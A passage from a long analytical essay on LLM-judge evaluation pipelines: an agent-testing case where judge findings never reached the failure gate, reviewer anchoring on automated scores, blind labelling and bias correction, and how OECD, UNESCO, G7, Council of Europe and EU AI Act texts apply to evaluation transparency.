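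The records suggest that the LLM judge could detect the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirming an order or with the cart. The rubric's only categories were understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Its findings had no effect on which conversations failed, because nobody had connected its scores to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had stopped replying.

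The rubric and the missing connection explain most of the silence, but the judge also had limits. Many defects only show up when someone compares parts of a conversation. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the last reply for tone can't detect whether the cart contains dairy. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the contents of the cart before and after each step, adding categories for such defects and letting them trigger the gate. They haven't tested these changes.

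Connecting the notes directly to the gate would probably give Lumivate the same problem as MagicSchool. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. Two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or 16 in total (20%). If those 80 are typical, at most about a third of the notes were on conversations where either reader would have found a defect. Each reader missed defects the other caught, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Lumivate would still need to measure the notes' precision before letting them block anything.

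The count of 23 problems is less certain than the finding that the gate flagged nothing. A single analyst made the count, though they recorded a problem only when it recurred. The simulated customers also made unusually many complicated requests, so real customers would probably encounter fewer of these defects. Neither limitation affects the finding that the gate did not use the judge's output, because the researchers confirmed this in the code.

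### Checks for each failure

MagicSchool's judges sent reviewers too many outputs. A team looking only at the queue would notice this within days, because reviewers complain about false alarms. Lumivate's gate sent reviewers nothing, and an empty queue is easy to mistake for good news. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help with the second problem either, because it works by adjusting the rate of flags, and a gate that never flags anything leaves nothing to adjust.

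The quickest way to test a gate that raises no flags is to plant a bad output and see whether it reaches a reviewer. MagicSchool's severe cases would have exposed Lumivate's fault on the first try, if the team had followed them to the reviewer's screen. Testing the judge alone would not have been enough, because the judge was already detecting problems. A team should also compare the counts at each stage. If the judge writes 125 notes and the gate raises no flags, the team should find out what happened to the notes. The rubric also needs an "other" category, and a person should read what ends up there, so that new kinds of defect don't get filed under brand voice and missed.

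Random audits would have worked well for Lumivate. If 20% of the conversations contain a defect, a reviewer who reads ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one. Random audits work badly for MagicSchool, where real failures are so rare that a reviewer might read hundreds of answers and find none. MagicSchool would learn more from reading a sample of the split verdicts, in which at least one run failed the answer, because missed failures are probably more common there than among answers that passed on the first run. A panel stops at the first pass, so the team would have to let some panels finish to find all the splits. The team should also write new test cases of moderate severity, avoid using them for tuning, and run them again whenever a supplier updates a model.

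## When reviewers see the automated score first

A reviewer who sees an automated "fail" beside an answer judges the answer with that score in mind. People tend to stay close to the first opinion they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

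Following the judge can improve a label, because the judge may have flagged a fault that the reviewer would have missed. But evaluators also use human labels to measure the judge, and labels that follow the judge are unsuitable for that purpose.

### How drift weakens the correction

Suppose the furniture shop's panel sees the judge's verdict on all 10,000 answers before voting, and adopts that verdict for half of the answers where it would otherwise have disagreed. The panel then accepts 400 of the 800 bad answers that the judge passed, and rejects 200 of the 400 good answers that the judge failed.

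| | Blind labels | Labels after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the panel accepts | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Agreement with the judge | 88% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Measured specificity | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Squared correlation, ρ² | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Corrected share of acceptable answers | 80% | 82% |

The judge is exactly as accurate as before, but every measure of it has improved. The gap between the judge's 84% and the panel's figure has halved, so the correction takes off two points instead of four. If the panel gives way on a share *a* of its disagreements with the judge, the corrected estimate is on average

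80% + *a* × 4 points.

A panel that always gave way would agree with the judge perfectly and leave the 84% uncorrected.

The drift also makes the wrong figure look more precise. It raises ρ², so the standard error of PPI++ with 400 labels falls from 1.6 points to 1.2. With 1,000 labels, the 95% interval would typically run from 80.4% to 83.6% and exclude the true 80%. In a comparison of the two models, the rival from the judge's own family has a false two-point lead. Blind labels for both models would remove that lead, but after this much drift one point of it would remain.

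### Experiments with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this drift in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

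The overlap between the crowd's themes and GPT-4's was 40% when workers saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The researchers then used the labels as the standard for scoring GPT-4. Its F1 score, which counts both missed and wrongly added themes and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions could also change what a researcher concluded about the community. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19.

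The workers felt more confident with GPT-4's suggestions but saved no time. They spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, although some of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions helped.

These themes leave a lot of room for interpretation, and unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so the drift would probably be smaller on a clearer task. The experiment also doesn't show that the unaided labels were better, because it had no answer key and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have corrected workers' oversights.

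In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) describe how assessors from the US standards institute NIST judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence in an AI-written answer fully, partly or not at all. The assessors matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they could see it. With full support worth 1 and partial support 0.5, GPT-4o's average was 11.0 percentage points above the assessors' when they worked from scratch and 8.6 points above when they could see its label. Correcting GPT-4o's average to match the assessors' would therefore have meant a change about a fifth smaller if the assessors had seen its labels. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the difference.

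Another person reread 537 of the disagreements from scratch. This reader agreed with GPT-4o on just over half of them and with the original assessor on about a third. The assessors had sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One reader's judgments are weak evidence, but some of the movement towards GPT-4o was probably an improvement.

### Wrong suggestions

When the correct answers are known, it is easier to tell whether an automated score improves reviewers' judgments or they simply defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion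 was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were staged and the error rate was high, so these figures don't predict accuracy in a clinic, but they are strong evidence that seeing an automated score can sway even experts' labels.

The interface can push reviewers towards agreement by making disagreement more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the others and missed more real errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall, and an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would not notice the change.

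A shop that asks employees for a reason only when they mark an answer as failing creates the same imbalance. Reasons for failures are too useful to give up, but the shop can also ask for a short reason for passes, or collect a batch of verdicts before asking for any reasons.

Beck and colleagues also found that people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of slips such as a changed digit, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. No group worked without the suggestions, so participants may have missed some of the errors anyway.

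### Where assistance improves labels

Professional translators seem to resist bad suggestions better and also gain something from good ones. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had translators score English–German translations in which GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The time per segment, which determines the bill, fell only from 58 seconds to 52. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but much of that drop came from dividing the time by more marked errors. GPT-4 supplied about 1.5 per segment before the assisted translators began, while translators who worked unaided marked only 0.45.

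The assisted translators' scores agreed better with each other than the unaided translators' did, with a rank correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.38, though the marks may simply have influenced them all in the same way. Their scores were also closer to an earlier expert annotation of the same translations, which is stronger evidence that the marks improved their scoring. Zouhar and colleagues still warn against using such labels to evaluate metrics, because the labels favour the metric that supplied the marks. The labels may also favour related systems, since GPT-4's marks and the assisted translators both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first.

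Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, also gave professional translators texts with errors already marked, without saying whether a person or a program had marked them. Starting from automatic marks saved 12% of the time for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. The translators kept only about half of the automatic marks unchanged and added roughly two new ones for each mark they were given. Their work was compared with annotations that people had made and revised without any automatic marks, which makes the test fair. It agreed with those annotations better than unaided work did in all but one comparison, which was a tie.

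### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest remedy is to record the reviewer's verdict before showing the judge's. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, build this rule into a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers. After the reviewer completes an independent evaluation, the tool shows it beside the AI's, highlights the differences, and gives the AI's reasons for each criterion with excerpts from the document and the relevant guidelines. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs what they do. The researchers demonstrated the tool on a single research paper and did not test whether the rule improves reviews.

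The evidence for the rule comes from other kinds of judgement. In two experiments on legal verdicts, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people who judged before seeing incorrect AI support were more accurate than those who judged after seeing it. Seeing correct support first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second experiment. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar benefit from judging first in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Neither study involved people checking an LLM judge, but that task is similar enough that the findings probably apply.

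Reviewers who judge first can still change their minds when they see the automated score. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made their own identification before seeing AI advice. In one group, 9.0% switched to wrong advice, and in the other, 3.9% did. Evaluators should therefore store reviewers' verdicts from before and after they see the score. They should use the first verdict to measure the automated judge and can use the second to decide what happens to the output.

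The second verdict is worth collecting because people overlook things. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) inferred facts about speakers from short texts and saw the model's labels only after making their own. On texts where the two disagreed, the labels the annotators had originally applied were usually right, but for most labels they had missed many cases, often around half. For example, they overlooked that someone complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian was probably a vegetarian.

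This approach requires a full reading of every output, plus time to compare the verdicts. Reviewers may also resent it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance, but users rated them less favourably than low-effort ones.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

A reviewer can get help finding evidence without seeing the AI rater's verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people check sentences from Gemini's answers for accuracy. An AI rater handled the sentences it was confident about, and people handled the other 280. Separate groups of people either worked unaided or saw different parts of the AI rater's output.

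Unaided people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the AI rater had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. When they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from sources, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%. The first gain was statistically significant, but the second could easily be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't help either.

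Combining the AI rater with people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy across all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% for the AI rater combined with unaided people and 87.7% for the AI rater alone. The people who saw the evidence worked in a later round, and some had practice from earlier rounds, so the evidence may not explain all of the two-point gain. Practice certainly mattered by the next round, when unaided accuracy across the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped these raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Evaluators who adopt this remedy should retest it as reviewers gain experience.

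Showing reviewers evidence chosen by the automated judge is also risky when their labels will be used to evaluate that judge. A judge that overlooks a shop's new returns policy will not quote it, so a reviewer who reads only the quotations may miss the same fault.

### Planted errors and blind second readings

Planted errors can reveal anchoring, though they don't prevent it. Riley and colleagues added error marks to correct parts of translations. Raters left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. Individual raters varied widely, and one English–German rater kept 78.8%. Zouhar and colleagues did the reverse, garbling part of a translation and leaving it unmarked. Assisted translators marked the garbled part 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unaided ones, although they were less likely to lower their overall score for it. Translators also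 accepted 84% of GPT-4's suggestions just before such an item but 73% just after, so planting errors can itself change how people review.

The shop needs to test reviewers with both bad answers marked "pass" and good answers marked "fail". Ten of either kind are enough to identify a reviewer who accepts nearly every automated verdict. Someone who typically accepts one wrong verdict in ten would accept five or more in only about one of 600 sets of ten, while someone who typically accepts eight in ten would almost always do so. The shop has to leave these planted answers out of its quality figures.

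To measure how much seeing the judge's verdict changes reviewers' ordinary labels, the shop could hide the verdict on a random half of the answers it sends for review and compare how often reviewers agree with the judge in each half. If agreement is 88% when the verdict is hidden and 94% when it is visible, 200 answers in each half would barely be enough to detect the difference, because the margin of error is 5.6 points. With 400 in each half, the margin is 3.9 points. A skilled person should then reread some of the answers blind to check whether seeing the verdicts made the labels better or just more alike.

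An automated second reader also needs to be blind to the results of earlier checks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) finds that a false claim from an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. But suppressing the influence of earlier checks can also remove helpful corrections.

Limits on workload have the weakest support. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, lists workload among the factors that can weaken human review and proposes testing the review step like any other control. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which anchoring grew when people had less time. In their own data, slower participants were more accurate after adjustment for attitudes and other characteristics, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. None of this evidence supports a particular limit on answers per hour.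 The shop could spread planted errors across the working day and shorten shifts if reviewers catch fewer of them towards the end of the day.

### Which labels have to stay blind

Whether a reviewer may see the judge's output depends on what the label is for.

| Use of the label | What the reviewer sees before the verdict |
|---|---|
| Measuring the judge or correcting its average | Nothing from the judge |
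| Random audit of answers the judge passed | Nothing from the judge |
| Tuning the judge's rubric | Nothing at first, then the judge's verdict and reasons |
| Deciding what to do with a flagged answer | The evidence, and the verdict if tests show that it helps |
| Settling a disagreement between judge and panel | Both verdicts, without their sources |

The rule against showing reviewers the automated score is strictest for the calibration set, which evaluators use to measure the automated judge. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to guess the score. If a queue contains only failed answers, they know the judge's verdict on each one, so evaluators should mix passed and failed answers and remove anything that reveals which is which.

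Two recent validations differed in whether reviewers saw the automated score first. For *RobustMAD* (2026), experts saw GPT-5's score and explanation for 370 answers and marked whether they agreed, which they did 93.8% of the time. The researchers chose this method because scoring the answers blind on five scales would have been laborious. They tried to limit anchoring by using experts who had not helped prepare the questions, but those experts could still anchor on the score they were shown. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two authors labelled 100 outputs, half of which the automated judge had passed, without seeing its verdict, its reasons or which model had produced the output. They agreed with the judge on 91% of outputs (kappa 0.82). This agreement rate is lower than RobustMAD's but is much better evidence, because the annotators could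 not simply accept the judge's verdict.

An evaluator who already has thousands of assisted labels can still use them in place of the judge's scores in PPI++, with a smaller random sample of blind labels to correct them. In the shop's example, the assisted labels average 82% and match the blind panel on 94% of answers, so they would work better than the judge's scores. The blind sample would remove the remaining two points of bias.

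## What international AI principles ask of an evaluation

The furniture shop's corrected estimate is that people would accept about 79.3% of its system's answers, give or take three points. If the shop publishes that number, it must also decide how much to reveal about its method. Four international texts are relevant to that decision. They cover AI systems in general and do not mention LLM judges, so applying them to an evaluation takes some interpretation.

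### Legal force

The earliest of these sets of principles is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. Its recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that sign up are expected to do their best to follow it. The principles apply to every "AI actor", meaning anyone who takes an active part in building, testing or running an AI system, so they cover a shop that runs such a system as well as the company that made the model. The OECD revised the text in 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. Its next report on how governments apply the recommendation is due by 2029. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the principles.

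UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is also voluntary. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote it mainly for governments, but it offers ethical guidance to companies and researchers too.

The G7's 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has a narrower audience. This voluntary code is for developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, and not for businesses that only use their products. The G7 promised to work on ways of monitoring whether developers follow the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework for this in February 2025. Developers who choose to take part answer a questionnaire about how they identify and test for risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. These reports make developers easier to compare, but they rely on the developers'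 own accounts of their work.

The fourth text is a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries that join the treaty must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

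The treaty is not yet in force. According to the legal journal eucrim, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs all three member ratifications.

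The EU's AI Act, by contrast, binds companies directly, and the EU has declared that it will use the Act to apply the treaty to private companies. Most of the Act's testing duties apply to general-purpose models and to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk duties, so a company has to check which ones already apply to it. The shop's main duty would be to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system.

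### The phrase "procedural transparency"

None of the four international texts uses the phrase "procedural transparency", and some similar phrases in them have other meanings. UNESCO suggests certification schemes that could audit whether organisations follow "procedural requirements", but it doesn't list the requirements. The treaty's article on "Procedural safeguards" concerns the rights of people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. They might get a human review of a decision, for example, but the article doesn't entitle them to know how the system was tested.

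The closest wording is in the treaty's explanatory report, where the Council of Europe recommends "process transparency and documentation protocols" so that outsiders can find out whether developers followed the rules. It adds "as appropriate", which gives each country a lot of discretion.

Several clauses in international AI principles together cover most of what procedural transparency means for an evaluation. The OECD asks AI actors to ensure traceability for "datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", and it defines that lifecycle to include "test, evaluate, verify and validate". An evaluator who meets this requirement should be able to reconstruct a test from its records, including which outputs it used, who or what judged them, and which rubric applied.

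Traceability doesn't require publication. The stated purpose of the OECD's traceability clause, which moved to its accountability principle in 2024, is to allow people to analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries. An organisation that kept complete records privately and showed them to an inspector would satisfy it. The case for publishing rests on other clauses, such as the one in the Council of Europe's explanatory report which suggests that transparency may include telling the public how a system "was designed, tested and deployed". The same report calls for the ability to trace decisions back to specific people or organisations, which covers who has the final say in an evaluation.

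A scorer's error rates have the weakest support in the four texts, none of which mentions them. The nearest clause is the OECD's request for information about an AI system's "capabilities and limitations". If the shop published its judge's uncorrected 84%, readers would overestimate the system's capabilities. But the shop could avoid that by publishing the corrected 79.3% and its margin of error, without revealing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. That might be enough for a customer, but an auditor would need the sensitivity and specificity to check the correction.

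### Disclosure, explanation and oversight

People who call for transparent AI often merge three demands: disclosure of how a system was tested, an explanation of a particular output, and human oversight of decisions. An organisation can meet any one of them without the others. The shop could publish its rubric, sample and error rates and still be unable to tell a customer why its chatbot said a tall wardrobe needs no wall bracket. An explanation of that answer wouldn't show how often the chatbot makes such mistakes. An employee could also approve every answer about wall brackets without the shop explaining or publishing anything.

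The G7 governments are the most specific about disclosure. The Hiroshima code asks developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release, describing the system's important limitations, the evaluations of its risks to safety, security, society and human rights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The code asks for details only about evaluations of risks. A developer could therefore explain at length how it tested whether the system would help with weapons, but give a single unexplained score for the quality of ordinary answers.

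UNESCO also encourages standards for annotating datasets, so that users can easily find out how a dataset was made and what properties it has. Its recommendation is about data for developing and using AI systems, but a calibration set of human labels is also an annotated dataset. One of the most important facts about how the shop made its set is whether reviewers saw the judge's verdict before giving their own.

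The AI Act is binding and requires more detail than the voluntary code, but it makes less public because most of the documentation goes to regulators. Providers of high-risk systems must document their testing procedures, test data and metrics, and keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and results. These records give regulators a much better chance of finding a faulty evaluation than the code does.

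The demand for explanations protects the people an output affects. The OECD asks for plain information about the factors and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", and for enough information to let people challenge outputs that harm them. UNESCO wants people to learn the reasons for decisions that affect their rights and to be able to put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. For AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, the treaty requires enough information for people to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". The Hiroshima code has no comparable provision for individuals.

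An evaluation of customer-service answers will rarely raise this issue, because the judge's verdicts are about the shop's product, not a person. But if a school uses the same kind of judge to grade essays, each verdict is a decision about a student, who should be able to ask for the reasons and have a teacher look again. UNESCO calls for strict requirements on AI that assesses learners' abilities. The AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions.

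The judge could supply a written reason for each grade, but as Mondal and Bhardwaj pointed out, a model's stated reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. The Council of Europe accepts that even a system's designers often can't trace exactly how it produced an output, and it therefore treats transparency as a matter of degree. A school could reasonably offer the rubric, the passages that lost marks and a new grade from a human, without claiming to know what happened inside the model.

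The texts support a more limited demand for human oversight than reading everything, which is how people often interpret it. UNESCO insists that responsibility must always rest with people or legal entities, but it accepts that people may choose to hand over control in limited contexts. It says a human should make the final decision when the decision is a matter of life and death or hard to reverse, and always on diagnosis and treatment. This is close to the division of labour in the earlier examples, where the shop's judge settles most individual answers but a doctor approves every discharge letter.

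The OECD asks for the capacity to oversee AI systems and, since 2024, for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Council of Europe pays more attention to the overseers, who should, where appropriate, have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and can review a decision before or after it takes effect. Its explanatory report also lists automation bias among the well-documented problems with AI systems. The AI Act makes a similar point binding by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Rushed sign-offs are probably not the oversight these drafters had in mind.

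### Two routes to a layered evaluation

These texts apply to a layered evaluation in two ways. First, the evaluation provides evidence about the system it tests. The treaty requires countries to make developers test AI systems, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes. UNESCO recommends broad testing of systems that could threaten human rights, in real-world conditions if necessary. The Hiroshima code calls for internal and independent external testing at several points in a system's life, using "a combination of methods". A layered evaluation is one such combination, although the G7 did not specify how much of the testing people should do.

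These clauses require tests but set no standard for how accurate the tests must be, which is a serious gap. A developer could comply with their literal wording by using a judge that passes every output. UNESCO and the G7 both recognise that more detailed rules are needed. UNESCO calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", and the G7 encourages developers to help write technical standards for testing methods.

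The other route treats the LLM judge as an AI system in its own right, which closes part of this gap. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The treaty uses almost the same definition. An LLM judge receives an answer and a rubric and infers a verdict. At Netflix, that verdict directly determined whether members saw an explanation. A judge that only contributes to an average has a less direct influence, through the decisions the developer makes after seeing the average.

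The Council of Europe distinguishes AI from simpler software that carries out rules written entirely by people. By that distinction, BLEU and ROUGE would not count as AI, but BERTScore and CLIPScore probably would because they rely on trained models.

If the judge is an AI system, its error rates are among its limitations, which makes the case for disclosing them much stronger. The traceability clause would cover the judge's model version, rubric and settings. The rule about testing after significant changes would apply when a supplier upgrades the underlying model, as happened at MagicSchool. An evaluator who tested the judge with another LLM judge would have to test that one too. Testing against human labels avoids this chain of tests because people are not AI systems, although the labels also need to be checked.

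The treaty limits this second route in two ways. It covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and judging answers about sofas is unlikely to do so. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could cause such interference. A developer's evaluation of an unreleased model may therefore fall outside the treaty. If the system later becomes available, the Council of Europe still expects it to comply in principle, including in how its developers designed and built it.

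If a developer tests an unreleased model with a judge that anyone can already buy, the exemption seems to cover the model but not necessarily the judge. The OECD's principles have no exemption for research, but they qualify most duties with phrases such as "appropriate to the context".

### Eight requirements for an evaluation

The clauses support eight requirements, but no single text contains all of them. References are to principles in the OECD text, paragraphs in the UNESCO text, actions in the Hiroshima code, and articles of the treaty or paragraphs of its explanatory report.

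| Requirement | Main basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The evaluator publishes what it tested, who or what judged the outputs, and by which criteria | Hiroshima code, action 3; Council of Europe, paragraphs 57–58 |
| 2. The evaluator reports the limitations of the system and of the judge, including the judge's error rates | OECD, 1.3 |
| 3. Records link the published result to the outputs, labels, judge version and decisions behind it | OECD, 1.5; UNESCO, 43; Hiroshima code, action 1 |
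| 4. An identifiable person or organisation answers for the result | UNESCO, 35 and 42; Council of Europe, article 9 |
| 5. People with the necessary skill and authority can overrule the judge | OECD, 1.2 and 1.4; Council of Europe, paragraph 103 |
| 6. Someone independent can examine the evaluation | UNESCO, 53; Hiroshima code, action 1; Council of Europe, paragraph 109 |
| 7. The evaluator tests again after a significant change to the system or the judge | Council of Europe, article 16 |
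| 8. People whose rights a verdict affects can learn the reasons and contest it | OECD, 1.3; UNESCO, 38; Council of Europe, article 14 |

The second requirement requires the most interpretation, because it depends on counting the judge as an AI system and its error rates as limitations. The third and fourth are the best supported, since several of the texts contain them almost word for word.

Evaluators can also have good reasons to withhold information. The Council of Europe allows countries to balance transparency against privacy, trade secrets and security, and the G7 wants reporting to protect intellectual property. A developer could cite these provisions to keep its test questions secret, which also makes it harder to tune a model to them. Netflix could give similar reasons for keeping its writing criteria confidential. Confidentiality is a much weaker excuse for keeping poor records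 or refusing an independent audit, because an auditor can inspect secret material without publishing it.

How much an evaluator has to do also depends on the stakes. The treaty ties its measures to the severity and probability of harm, and UNESCO warns that certification should not burden small businesses with excessive administration. The shop could probably meet the first four requirements for its answers about deliveries and sofas with a single published page and a well-kept folder of labels. Its answers about fixing furniture to a wall should have their own error rates and an outside check.

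## Whether a layered evaluation is transparent

Some evaluators claim that combining automated scores with human judgement makes an evaluation transparent. The clearest claim comes from banking, where US banks must examine a model's design and results before using it. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test systems that answer questions from a fixed set of documents. Software sorts the documents into topics, samples from each topic and has a language model write test questions. Automated metrics score the answers, and people label a sample. The evaluator uses the labels to bring the scores into line with human judgement and to show how uncertain the scores are. Sudjianto and colleagues call the result "scalable, transparent, and interpretable". NIST (2025) also uses "transparent" to describe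 a pilot that combined experts' annotations with testers' impressions in tree-shaped summaries.

Jabbour and colleagues also favour combining human and automated evaluation, and they recommend openness about the process separately. That seems right, because a company could run a careful layered evaluation and publish only a single number.

### What the layers contribute

Layering improves transparency most by revealing error rates. If the furniture shop used only its LLM judge, it could publish the prompt and the 84% pass rate, but neither the shop nor its readers would know how often the judge was wrong. With the panel's 400 labels, the shop can measure the judge's errors and list the 50 disagreements, which would show an outsider where the judge's standard differs from people's.

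The table compares what layering contributes to each of the eight requirements with what it leaves to the evaluator.

| Requirement | What layering contributes | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published judges and criteria | A written rubric | Publish it, and describe who applied it |
| 2. Reported limitations and error rates | Labels that make the judge's errors measurable | Report the rates and their uncertainty |
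| 3. Traceable records | Pairs of human and automated verdicts | Keep the versions, settings and sampling method |
| 4. Someone who answers for the result | Nothing | Name a person or organisation |
| 5. Power to overrule the judge | People who read some of the outputs | Give them authority, time and evidence |
| 6. Independent examination | Material for an outsider to check | Let the outsider in |
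| 7. Testing after changes | A procedure to repeat | Repeat it with fresh labels |
| 8. Reasons and a way to contest | Possibly a person who can look again | Tell the people affected, and answer them |

Layering therefore produces much of the evidence that transparency requires, but an evaluator can keep all of it in a drawer.

### Opaque scorers and open procedures

One objection is that no procedure can make an LLM judge transparent. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of scoring written and spoken test answers from most to least transparent. Human rating comes first, with "full transparency". Programs that measure features tied to the rubric, such as grammar, come second, followed by programs that use general features of language, and then programs that predict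 human ratings from a language model's vectors. Prompted language models come last, with "no transparency".

The ranking measures how far anyone can trace a score back to the rubric, and on that point it is hard to dispute. But nobody can inspect a human rater's thinking either. Testing organisations trust raters because they train and certify them, include answers with already agreed scores among the work to be rated, and have two people score some of the work. An evaluator can document similar checks on an LLM judge. Casabianca and colleagues ask for the reasons for choosing the model, the prompting strategy, any fine-tuning, and its agreement with people both at the start and during use. They want more evidence for a prompted model than for older scoring programs because its workings are hidden. Their ranking is therefore a good argument for checking LLM judges more thoroughly, but it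 doesn't show that an evaluation using one can't be transparent.

Sudjianto and colleagues respond to the same problem by avoiding LLM judges. They expect banks to have trouble justifying such a judge to regulators and warn that it may share the misconceptions of the model it scores. They prefer metrics such as BERTScore, which compare vectors. This makes the last step of the calculation easy to explain, but the vectors still come from a neural network. A bank could publish the exact formula and still be unable to explain why "approved" scored close to "declined". Their framework also uses a language model to write the test questions, so an opaque model still influences the result.

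### Choices that readers can't see

Every layer adds decisions about sampling, thresholds and disagreements that can change the result. With the same answers and labels, the shop could report 79.0%, 79.3%, 79.5% or 79.9%, depending on how it uses the judge's scores. These differences hardly matter, but how the shop treats doubtful answers could matter far more. If raters mark 5% of answers "maybe", counting them as acceptable instead of unacceptable raises the result by five points, which is more than the margin of error. The shop could also leave out all answers about fixing furniture to a wall, on the grounds that an employee approves them anyway.

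Human review alone involves some of these choices, but a layered evaluation involves more. In Sudjianto and colleagues' framework, the evaluator must choose how to group documents and how heavily to sample each topic. An evaluator who tries several combinations and reports only the most flattering one can mislead readers even if they describe every step truthfully.

The best protection is to write down the choices before seeing the results. For evaluations that average a judge's scores, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) also recommends reporting whether the judge is too generous or too strict, and showing how the share of passing outputs changes as the pass mark moves. Readers need to know, for example, if a new model leads when the pass mark is 4 out of 5 but trails when it is 3.

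### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdicts

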